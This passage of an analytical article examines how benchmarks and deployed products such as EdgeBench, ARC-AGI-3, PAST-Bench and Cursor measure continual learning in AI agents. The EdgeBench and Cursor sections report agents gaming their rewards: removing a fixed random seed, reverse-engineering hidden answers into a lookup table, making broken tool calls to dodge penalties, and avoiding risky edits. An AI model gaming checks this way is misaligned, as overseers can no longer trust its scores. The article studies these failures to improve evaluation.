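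This may inflate the human scores, since the participants knew their first games didn't count and might not have tried as hard to complete objectives. Epoch reviewed records of their play and found that nobody treated the early games as throwaway. A separate group who played only two scored games would give a fairer baseline, but it would need many more participants to average out individual differences. Applying the human formula to the models would be easier, because the first two games of their ten-game runs can be used the same way. That would make the models' scores less reliable as a measure of learning but more comparable with the human ones.

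The sample probably also overstates how well the average person learns the game. People who expect to enjoy a complex card game are more likely to sign up for up to 60 hours of it, and the two who left may have been learning more slowly than the rest. But some participants had played Earthborne Rangers before, which would raise their early scores and leave them less room to improve.

Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch has seen frontier models perform better on average than the median human and occasionally as well as the best human. This comparison is between final results, so a model that starts well ahead of people can reach the human median while learning much less than they do.

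### The charge of under-elicitation

Epoch hired Generality Labs, an independent benchmark auditor, to review the first version of EBR-bench in July. The auditors found no particular flaws in the game tasks and called the benchmark "extremely well constructed". They wrote that it "may measure" continual learning, but that "under-eliciting" weakens it, meaning that its setup fails to bring out what the models can do.

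They had seen agents write notes that contained contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies, so they suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it thinks the benchmark should measure both the ability and the inclination to keep good notes. It gave a similar reason for neither warning agents before compaction nor timing compaction to fit natural breaks in the game.

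The auditors also wanted all the models to use the same compaction method. Epoch found this compelling but still let each model use its own developer's method where one was available, as customers probably would. A difference between two companies' models may therefore partly reflect how well their software summarises a long game.

Another suggestion was to run the agents without notes or without compaction, to see which was responsible for the learning. Epoch considers this impractical because a single playthrough needs several compactions. It regards the learning score as an approximation of this test, since two games involve far fewer notes and compactions than ten. But the learning score can't show whether an improvement came from the notes or from the summaries that compaction produces. A further test could give the notes from a ten-game run to a fresh copy of the same model and have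 it play two games. If the copy did as well as the original, the notes alone could explain the improvement.

Some evidence supports the auditors. The version they reviewed compacted the history at 250,000 tokens, a limit that later lowered Claude Fable 5's result by about 2.5 objectives, so that setup could hold some models back. But before the launch, Epoch had tried adding code execution and using Claude Code and Codex as the harness, without significant improvement. The October results also show that the setup doesn't prevent a sufficiently capable model from learning.

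Epoch accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn, and says it prefers to test them "out of the box". That makes sense for predicting what an ordinary customer will see. The July results were good evidence that models with a simple harness didn't improve with practice, but much weaker evidence that the same models couldn't have improved with help. A developer with a strong reason to get more out of a model would provide that help.

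### Learning results and the public charts

Epoch stopped publishing its interactive charts of learning in September 2026 because they were hard to keep up to date and readable. It now analyses internally how scores change from game to game, the learning scores, the effect of the strategy guide and the variety of decks. The benchmark's page no longer shows detailed human results, only lines for the average and the best participant. The October learning scores appear on the page in Epoch's reply to the auditors. Epoch plans to write articles about notable findings.

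The four remaining charts show each model's topline score, either as a ranking or plotted against release date, training compute or general capability. The general capability chart compares a model's score with what its results on other benchmarks would predict. A model that scores well above the prediction might be a good learner, but it might equally be particularly good at card games. The regular charts combine what a model could do from the start with what it learned by playing, so anyone using EBR-bench as an early warning of learning on the job has to wait for Epoch's articles.

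## ARC-AGI-3 and EdgeBench: how fast agents learn inside one new environment

Two agents can reach the same level at a game after very different amounts of practice. *Learning speed* is how much experience an agent needs to reach a given level, where experience means what it has tried in the environment and what happened as a result. Computing is measured separately, since an agent that reasons for an hour between two moves uses a lot of computing but gains only one move's worth of experience. At work, experience is often scarcer than computing. The shop's agent can think about the refunds table all night, but it may find out that a figure is wrong only after sending it to a colleague.

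ARC-AGI-3 measures learning speed by counting moves in short games. EdgeBench tracks an agent's score over at least 12 hours of realistic work.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would be little help. They published 25 of the games and kept 110 private for testing.

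The measure is *action efficiency*, which compares the agent's number of moves with a person's. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous contest, treats this as the same thing as learning efficiency. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is:

level score = (human baseline actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

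If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 40 scores about 6%. The foundation stops any agent that reaches five times the baseline. The maximum of 1.15 limits the credit for shortcuts, so a trick like Astra's card in EBR-bench couldn't dominate the result.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth makes up a third of the score. The total score is the average over all the games, so it combines how many levels an agent finishes with how efficiently it finishes them. An agent could score 25% by finishing every level in twice as many moves as the human baseline, or by matching that baseline on a few levels and failing the rest.

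The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. This leaves out everyone who got stuck, so the baseline is stricter than it sounds. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they saw. On the 25 public games, they made 342 attempts and reached the end in 145, or 42%. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

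### From below 1% to 99.9%

No frontier model scored above 1% at the launch. These are some of the best scores since then on the private games, under the foundation's standard harness:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score, % |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 |

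GPT-5.5, released in April, had scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 5's score was the record when ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported it on July 24, and Astra doubled it less than six weeks later. The December figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results.

Astra's better-known score of 99.9% came from a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction when the history gets long. The standard harness discards that reasoning after every move but keeps the text of the model's replies, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. When the history grows past 175,000 characters, the standard harness drops the oldest messages.

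ARC Prize ran Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Own notes only, % | Reasoning preserved, % |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The amount of reasoning made little difference to Astra's score when it used the adapter. At maximum reasoning effort without the adapter, Astra scored 34 points lower than it did with the adapter and no reasoning. An agent with its reasoning switched off should have little private reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's benefit at that setting may come mostly from compaction.

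The 99.9% run, which used the adapter, also cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 versus $26,098). The 62.7% run probably cost more because a model that doesn't retain its plans has to work them out again on each move.

### Whether the score belongs to the model or the system

The fair comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, both on the standard harness. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that those two scores come from different harnesses.

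But the article's title overstates the case. In July, OpenAI had already tested Sol with preserved reasoning and compaction, which raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. With similar settings, Astra scored 99.9% on the private games, which are harder. So Astra, the newer model, did far better with either harness, and the choice of harness made a large difference to both models.

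Both figures depend on the harness as well as the model. The standard harness tests whether a model can work out the rules and decide what to write down, while the adapter removes most of the difficulty of deciding what to write down. The score with the adapter is a better guide to how well a product will cope with unfamiliar software, since OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex. The standard score is more informative about how well a model takes notes.

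The choice of harness can change which model comes first. In the December results, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists each model's best score without naming the harness, and its score for Fable 5.2 is 97.7%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter. A reader who saw only the higher scores would think these three models were almost equally good.

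ARC Prize originally wanted to keep special harnesses off its official leaderboard because their designers can build in the answers. It had found that one harness, which Duke University researchers designed around a few public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Preserved reasoning and compaction are general features that any customer can use, and François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted them as fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

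### Whether fewer moves mean faster learning

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected before the launch that efficiency would continue to distinguish people from AI, because a model that solved a game would probably need much more exploration than a person would. Instead, frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. If that pattern holds, differences between models' scores mostly reflect how many levels they figure out.

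Astra's advantage in moves is strong evidence that it learns these games quickly, but it probably overstates how much faster it learns than people do, because the count includes moves spent carrying out a plan as well as moves spent finding out the rules. Suppose two players each need 10 moves to work out the rules of a level whose shortest solution is 20 moves. If the first then takes 40 moves to solve it and the second takes 20, their totals are 50 and 30. The second player used 40% fewer moves but learned the rules no faster. Subtracting the length of the shortest solution from both totals doesn't fix this, because the first player's 20 extra moves remain. To compare learning speed, a tester would have to identify when each player first understood the rules.

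The human participants also had little reason to save moves. They earned $5 for each game they completed, however many actions they took, and clicking around is a quick way for a person to explore. A model is not under the same time pressure and can plan at length before it acts. Astra needed less experience than people, but its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

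Part of the earlier gap between people and models may have come from models' difficulty reading the grids rather than from slower learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text-based games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games without the grids. People were not more efficient than models on these games, as they had been on the originals. The foundation had argued that reading the grids wasn't the limiting factor, since Opus 4.6 could solve a game with the Duke harness. But that harness lets a model analyse its history with code, which could also help it read a grid. Five games are too few to settle this, but they are a reason not to attribute all of the jump from 0.5% to 99.9% to faster learning.

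Training on similar games may also contribute. The foundation thinks developers' models had effectively been trained for its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not, so it designed the private games to differ from the public ones. That makes memorised solutions unlikely, but a model could still have learned good general strategies for exploring puzzle games.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but says it is not claiming the model is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move always gets the same response. Offices don't work this way, so the shop's agent may do the same thing on two days and get different reactions, and nobody may ever tell it that it has finished.

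### EdgeBench: 12 hours of work with feedback

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer and more realistic work. The researchers, mostly from ByteDance's Seed group, assembled 134 tasks in science, software engineering, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Agents can work on each task for at least 12 hours. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which the researchers recorded their time.

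The agent gets feedback from its own tests, which it can run without limit, and from a judge, which runs hidden tests on submitted work and returns a score or comments. The harness also scores the work at regular intervals without notifying the agent, so the researchers can follow its progress between submissions.

In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The judge's feedback showed that the weakest part was the motion of the two black holes, so the agent concentrated on that for an hour and raised its score for that part from 64 to 89. By the end, its overall score had risen from 42.8 to 67.

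Averaged over all 134 tasks, the best scores so far rose as follows for three of the five models:

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made this progress in one study, but EBR-bench, from the same month, found almost no improvement with practice in either model.

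The models' ranking may depend on the harness here too. Opus 4.8 mostly ran with a million-token context, and GPT-5.5 with about a quarter of that. On 42 of the tasks, cutting Opus's context to 200,000 tokens lowered its final score by 4.4 points, which is more than its lead over GPT-5.5.

### The log-sigmoid curve

Zhu and colleagues found that a *log-sigmoid* curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale, fits the average scores closely:

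S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the average of the best scores reached by hour t. S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there. β sets how concentrated the progress is in time. Reaching three quarters of the ceiling takes nine times as long as reaching one quarter when β = 1, but only three times as long when β = 2.

For example, a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 0.8 hours and β = 1 give scores of 39.3 after two hours, 48.5 after six and 51.6 after 12. With these parameters, chosen here for illustration, the scores are within half a point of Opus 4.8's. The first two hours add more than three times as many points as the next ten.

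The researchers report an average R² of 0.998. R² measures how much of the variation in the data a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. They call the pattern a scaling law, by analogy with the formulas that relate a model's performance to the scale of its training.

The fit doesn't justify that name. Three other S-shaped curves fit the data almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. Even a straight line on the logarithmic scale was off by only 0.72 points. Zhu and colleagues accept that the evidence is for an S-shape in general. They prefer the log-sigmoid partly because they can derive it from a theory in which solving one part of a task helps to unlock others.

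They also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the rest, with a typical error below one point. This is a better test than R², but still an easy one because scores changed little in the later hours. Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between the sixth and twelfth hours, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 2, so an error of nearly a point could be a large part of the change.

### How averaging makes the curve smooth

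Scores on individual tasks don't follow the average curve. Some rise steadily, while others stay flat for hours and then jump. ByteDance Seed's summary of the work, *EdgeBench* (2026), says that each model's average combines 402 score curves, from three runs of each task. The fit improves steadily as the average includes more tasks.

Averaging could produce a smooth curve even if no agent learned gradually. Suppose every task depends on one insight that raises the score from 0 to 100 in a single jump. The average score at any time is then the percentage of tasks on which the jump has happened. If a few jumps come early, a few come late and most fall in between on a logarithmic time scale, the average follows a smooth S-shaped curve. Its midpoint and steepness would reflect how difficulty varies across the tasks, so a different selection of tasks would give a different curve.

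Zhu and colleagues themselves describe the law as a property of many tasks together, and their theory requires the tasks to have similar midpoints and speeds. The curve may therefore be useful for predicting an agent's average progress over a large and varied workload, but it is of very little use for predicting when the shop's agent will master the refunds table.

### Counting only the best result so far

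The scores in the formula can't fall, because they record the best result up to each moment. An agent that learns nothing will therefore also have a rising curve if its results vary. Imagine one that submits random work, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely. The expected best score after n attempts is:

100 × n / (n + 1) = 100 / (1 + 1/n)

This gives 50 after one attempt, 80 after four and 90 after nine. The curve is exactly a log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of one attempt and β = 1. So a rising curve is not evidence of learning, even if it has this shape.

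The researchers encountered the problem while developing the tasks. An agent playing the dungeon game NetHack removed a fixed random seed, which made its results more variable and a lucky game more likely. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484. The researchers revised or excluded the tasks where they found such problems.

A separate experiment shows that luck doesn't explain all of the improvement. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six fresh starts of two hours each, with only the best of the six counted. The continuous runs scored 43.0 and the fresh starts scored 36.1. Both had the same total time, so the 6.9-point difference comes from keeping what the agent had accumulated.

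This is the most important result in the paper for anyone interested in learning, and it is much smaller than one might expect from the overall rise in the curves. It also reflects more than learning, because a fresh start discards the half-finished program as well as the lessons from writing it. Some of these tasks take experts weeks, so an agent could gain from the extra time simply by continuing to build. A tester could separate learning from continued building by deleting the agent's work after each two-hour period but letting it keep its notes.

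An agent may also learn the wrong thing. In an early version of a fluid dynamics task, the judge reported the error for each case. One agent used more than 400 submissions to calculate the hidden answers from those errors, then put them in a lookup table and scored 100%. The best physics-based solution scored 16.5%. The agent had learned quickly from feedback, but its lookup table would have been useless on a new flow.

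### The three-month doubling

Zhu and colleagues compared generations of models on 18 tasks, chosen because the models' first attempts had similar scores, about 7 out of 100 on average. They defined learning speed as points gained in two hours. It rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). A line through the two leading models at each date shows learning speed doubling roughly every three months.

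The researchers checked whether newer models were just making more submissions. Newer models didn't consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions improved on the previous best, which is good evidence that they get more out of each one.

It is less certain that they learn faster, in the sense of needing less experience to acquire the same knowledge. Models with similar first scores may have started with different knowledge, especially when all the scores are near the bottom of the scale. Two programmers may both fail a hard task at first, but the one who already knows more will probably fix the errors more easily. The budget is also fixed in hours, so a model that runs faster can do more of its own testing before each submission.

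The doubling can't continue for long on these tasks, because a model that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points. One that gained 30 in two hours could double that gain only once. The trend is based on eight months of releases and 18 tasks, so it is reasonable evidence of rapid improvement up to spring 2026 but a poor basis for forecasting 2027.

### What remains after the run

An agent needs to remember things for a while to do well on either benchmark. The later levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game require ideas from the earlier ones, and an EdgeBench agent has to keep track of hours of failed attempts. But the test ends when the game or task does, so neither benchmark measures whether the agent could play the same game a week later, or whether playing it helped with the next game.

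Astra's higher score may be a worse measure of lasting learning than its lower one. Unlike notes in a file, the reasoning that the adapter preserves is lost when the session ends, so an agent could learn a game almost perfectly with the adapter and remember nothing about it in the next session.

A small addition to ARC-AGI-3 would measure this. After a first run, the agent would play 20 other games and then return to the original with whatever its harness had saved:

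share of savings = (first-run actions − later actions) / (first-run actions − fewest possible actions)

If an agent finishes a game in 300 actions the first time and 180 the second, and the minimum possible is 150, it has saved 120 of a possible 150 actions, or 80%. A fresh copy of the agent would also have to play the game, in case the second run was just luckier. The foundation would also need new human data, because its participants had only one attempt at each game.

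## Workplace tasks and deployed products: what can be measured in real use

An office job lasts longer than 12 hours, and later assignments often depend on earlier ones. The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) imitates this with 120 tasks, each a series of five linked assignments called levels. More than 50 professionals wrote the tasks, which cover 89 jobs.

In one task, the agent works for a team whose chips use an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor design. At the first level, it lists the bug fixes in newer versions that affect the team's chips. It then measures the errors of a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the patched design for security, and writes a notice of known faults for customers. Later levels reuse the first level's list, and the last level repeats earlier tests on an even older chip.

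An agent can carry knowledge from one level to the next, such as how to use a tool, which approaches failed and what a colleague prefers. Its files also carry over, and in 88 of the 120 tasks a later level refers to files from an earlier one. An agent may therefore do well on a later level because its finished work is still in its folder, even if it learned nothing from doing that work.

The researchers ran 17 combinations of harness and model through all the tasks in one fixed order. They reset the files and simulated applications for each new task but let the agents keep their memories and skills. Each system did the whole benchmark twice, once with a single attempt per level and once with feedback and a retry after a failure. These are some of the results, in per cent:

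| Harness and model | Levels passed, one attempt | Levels passed, with retry | Tasks finished, one attempt | Tasks finished, with retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 6.7 | 19.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 11.7 | 17.5 |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3 | 33.7 | 8.3 | 15.8 |
| Hermes-Agent, Qwen3.8-Max | 25.7 | 26.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
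| OpenClaw, Qwen3.8-Max | 18.2 | 19.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Across all 17 systems, feedback and a retry raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 points.

### Why a retry is not the same as learning

The feedback identifies which part of the marking scheme the work failed, but not the exact requirement. The agent can then fix the work and resubmit it. It doesn't have to remember anything afterwards, so a successful retry is no evidence that it will avoid the same mistake later.

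Luck alone could produce a much bigger improvement. Suppose an agent never learns and has a 50% chance of passing any level on each attempt. It would pass 19% of the levels with one attempt per level and 46% with two, because every pass also unlocks the next level. The real systems improved far less, which suggests that their failures were mostly consistent. An agent that missed a requirement usually missed it again, even with a hint about where to look.

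More success on *first* attempts after feedback on earlier tasks would be better evidence of learning. The first level of each task suits this comparison because every agent gets to attempt it. If agents retain lessons from feedback, first attempts at these levels should succeed more often in the run with feedback than in the run without it, especially late in the sequence. The published pass rates for the feedback run include second attempts, so they can't show whether this happened.

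### All-or-nothing marking and locked levels

A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items at the first level and 37 at the last. If an agent had an independent 97% chance of getting each item right and could attempt every level, it would pass 56% of first levels and 32% of last levels. At 99% per item, it would pass 83% and 69%. An agent that improved from 50% to 80% per item would still pass almost no levels. All-or-nothing marking makes sense where one wrong figure ruins a report, but it can hide a lot of gradual learning.

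Failing a submission over a single item also magnifies marking errors. The language model that marks the work agreed with human markers on 96.9% of 732 items from 60 submissions. The remaining 23 or so disagreements could have changed the verdict on anywhere from 0 to 23 of those submissions.

An agent that fails a level can't attempt the rest of that task, and the remaining levels count as failures. The overall score is therefore the average of the shares of tasks on which the agent passed each level. For Claude Opus 5 with a retry:

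(85.8 + 56.7 + 39.2 + 33.3 + 23.3) / 5 = 47.7

Early levels account for most of this average. When Qwen3.8-Max ran in OpenClaw, about two thirds of the levels it passed were first levels, which don't depend on anything earlier in the task.

With a retry, the median system passed 55% of the second levels it reached and 80% of the fifth levels. The *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that both learning and selection may contribute to this increase, since the tasks an agent is still working on at level five are the ones that suited it from the start. The later figures also come from few tasks, with a median of 14 per system at the last step.

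The paper includes no run with memory off, so its scores can't show how much the agents gained from earlier tasks. The benchmark does allow an agent to start at a later level with the earlier files supplied. To measure what carries over within a task, a tester could use this option to compare an agent that had done the earlier levels with a fresh copy that had only the same files.

### PAST-Bench: personal assistants with memory on and off

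*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) did make this comparison, on simpler work. It has 26 scenarios for personal assistants, with about eight sessions each. Every session starts with an empty context, so the agent can benefit from earlier sessions only through what it saved. The researchers ran the later sessions with and without access to the saved material.

In one scenario, the agent learns that outside observers may appear in meeting summaries but must not receive the original notes. Later it has to share a note with "the people who should receive it". One agent sent the note to all four participants, including an observer, because it never checked the rule it had saved.

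The scenarios test four abilities: remembering a fact or preference, repeating a procedure, looking up stored information at the right moment, and using a correction in place of the old fact. This table shows the gain from memory for seven models in the same harness, Hermes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Facts | Procedures | Lookup | Corrections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
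| GLM-5.1 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Memory helped every model on every ability, though much less on procedures and lookup than on facts. The weak results on procedures are surprising because some of those prompts include an instruction to check the agent's saved skills.

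The table also shows that Kimi K2.6 gained more than GLM-5.1 on facts, while GLM-5.1 gained more on corrections. Their scores with memory follow the same pattern: Kimi K2.6 scored 0.83 on facts and 0.78 on corrections, while GLM-5.1 scored 0.74 and 0.90. This reversal hints that the two may be separate abilities, but the evidence is only suggestive because there were just five scenarios for facts and seven for corrections.

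Changing the harness altered the pattern even more. With MiniMax-M2.7, Hermes and another harness, nanobot, both gained 0.13 on average, but Hermes gained 0.26 on facts and 0.12 on corrections, while nanobot gained 0.06 on facts and 0.37 on corrections. A third harness, Agent-Zero, scored 0.08 lower on average with memory than without it.

Xue and colleagues also check whether a gain came from memory, using a separate score for whether the agent saved the right information, retrieved it and applied it correctly. Hermes scored 0.64 and nanobot 0.57. The researchers treat this as supporting evidence rather than proof, since an agent can retrieve a note and then get the answer some other way. They suggest deleting or corrupting the note to see whether the agent's behaviour changes, which would be a much stronger test.

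Their own improved harness, Hermes+, shows why testers should publish the scores behind a gain. With MiniMax-M2.7, its average gain from memory was 0.15, against 0.13 for Hermes, but both harnesses scored 0.66 with memory. Hermes+ had the larger gain because it scored lower without memory, and the difference between the gains was within the variation between runs. On corrections, Hermes+ scored higher than Hermes with memory (0.74 against 0.62). On procedures it scored lower (0.38 against 0.55), but its gain was only 0.07 smaller because it also scored lower without memory.

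The scenarios are synthetic and separate from one another, so an assistant never has to keep one person's many affairs in order for months. Evidence of that ability has to come from deployed products.

### Cursor: new weights every few hours

Most products that learn from use do so through stored text. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, also changes its models' weights. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe an early version, which trained the editor's autocomplete model on the suggestions that programmers accepted or rejected. The company later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. (According to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, the product is now called Grok Build but keeps its harness.)

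*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates its Composer model from real use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people working with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs the new version on its own tests and releases it if it finds no significant decline. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions a day.

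The company reports three results from A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. A/B tests are a good way to measure improvement in real use because a change in users or their projects affects both groups. But the post doesn't include sample sizes, margins of error, or the length of the tests.

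It also gives no figures for retention or forgetting. An A/B test that finds today's version better than another can't show whether Composer still has what it learned a month ago, or whether it has become worse at a rarely used programming language. Cursor may well track these things internally.

The check before each release gives some protection against forgetting. It includes CursorBench, which Epoch AI describes as a set of ambiguous, multi-file tasks from real Cursor sessions. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* reports that Cursor regularly refreshes the tasks. Refreshing them keeps the test relevant and makes memorised answers less likely, but scores from different months may not be comparable as a result.

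Small losses could also build up without any version failing a check. A new version every five hours makes 144 versions in 30 days. If each one lost 0.05 points on some old skill, far too little to detect, the total loss would be about 7 points. Comparing the newest version with one from a month earlier would reveal the loss that comparisons between consecutive versions miss.

Cursor's post describes two cases where Composer learned the wrong thing. Training originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues say they changed the rewards to fix both problems. To test retention, Cursor could recreate the original situations after another hundred updates and check whether either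 habit had returned.

### What makers of assistants with memory report

Makers of memory tools usually report benchmark scores, speed and cost. Mem0's developers reported a 26% relative improvement over OpenAI's memory feature on LoCoMo, the recall test with fairly short conversations, along with large savings in time and tokens. In September 2025, Anthropic said that combining a memory tool with automatic clearing of old context raised performance on an internal search test by 39%. Clearing the context alone raised it by 29%, so adding the memory tool accounted for only 10 percentage points of the gain.

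OpenAI's 2024 announcement of memory in ChatGPT explained what the assistant could remember and how to delete memories, but gave no measure of accuracy. The most useful figures for someone choosing an assistant would be how often it correctly uses a preference stated three months earlier, and how often it uses one that the person has since changed.

### The 2023 study of changes in ChatGPT

Outsiders can test a product themselves, but the results are easy to misread, as a well-known early attempt shows. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers appeared to fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

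The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero. They found that GPT-4's usual guess had changed from "prime" to "not prime", which is a change in behaviour but not necessarily a loss of ability. The programming result had a similar flaw. The test counted the June version's code as broken because of the formatting marks around it, without checking whether the code solved the problem.

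The objections explained only part of the effect. A revised version of the study added numbers that weren't prime and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The researchers attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. So the study showed that a product could change substantially within three months under the same name. Customers whose software ran the model's code automatically had a problem, even if the model could program as well as before.

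The changes came from OpenAI's training rather than from ChatGPT learning while deployed, but monitoring a learning agent involves the same difficulties. The monitoring system needs a balanced set of questions, and it should record separately whether an answer is correct and whether it has the expected form.

### A workable monitoring design

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether its data agent is learning. It should start by keeping a frozen copy of the agent from the first day, including the model, the harness and the empty notes file. If it also keeps the model and the notes separable, it can test four combinations on the same questions. Here are some invented scores:

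| | Empty notes | Six months of notes |
|---|---|---|
| First-day model | 70 | 78 |
| Current model | 75 | 76 |

If the shop looked only at the agent in use, it would see a rise from 70 to 76. Comparing all four scores shows that the notes raise the old model's score by 8 points but the new model's by only 1, and that the old model with the current notes would do better than the agent in use. The new model may already have much of the information in the notes, or it may have trouble following notes that another model wrote.

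The questions should include a fixed set of old tasks on which the shop retests the agent every month. The shop needs to save a copy of the database with these tasks so that the correct answers stay correct. Facts that have changed belong in a separate test of knowledge updating, where the old answer counts as wrong. The shop should run each test on a temporary copy of the agent and then delete the copy, or the agent may learn the test.

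Two hundred tasks would be a reasonable start, but too few to detect small changes. If the agent's true accuracy is 80%, the difference between two independent monthly scores has a typical error of 4 points, so a 3-point fall may be due to chance. Repeating the runs and comparing the agent's answers task by task would make the test more sensitive.

The fixed set mainly detects forgetting, so measuring retention of new lessons requires delayed tests. Each time a colleague corrects the agent, the shop can write several new questions that depend on the correction without mentioning it, and ask them after a day, a week and a month. A copy of the agent without the note recording the correction answers the same questions. The difference between their average scores over a few dozen lessons is the gain at each delay, and comparing the gains across delays shows what share the agent has retained.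 If the lesson was trained into the weights, the comparison copy has to be a version from before the update, which may differ in other ways too.

Finally, the shop needs a dated log of every change to the model, the harness and the notes. It should also record which notes the harness retrieved for each answer. If accuracy on refunds falls on a Tuesday, the shop can check the log to see whether the model changed on Monday or the agent rewrote its refund notes. When the shop controls changes to both the model and the notes, it should avoid making them on the same day.

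### Privacy, changing users and unannounced updates

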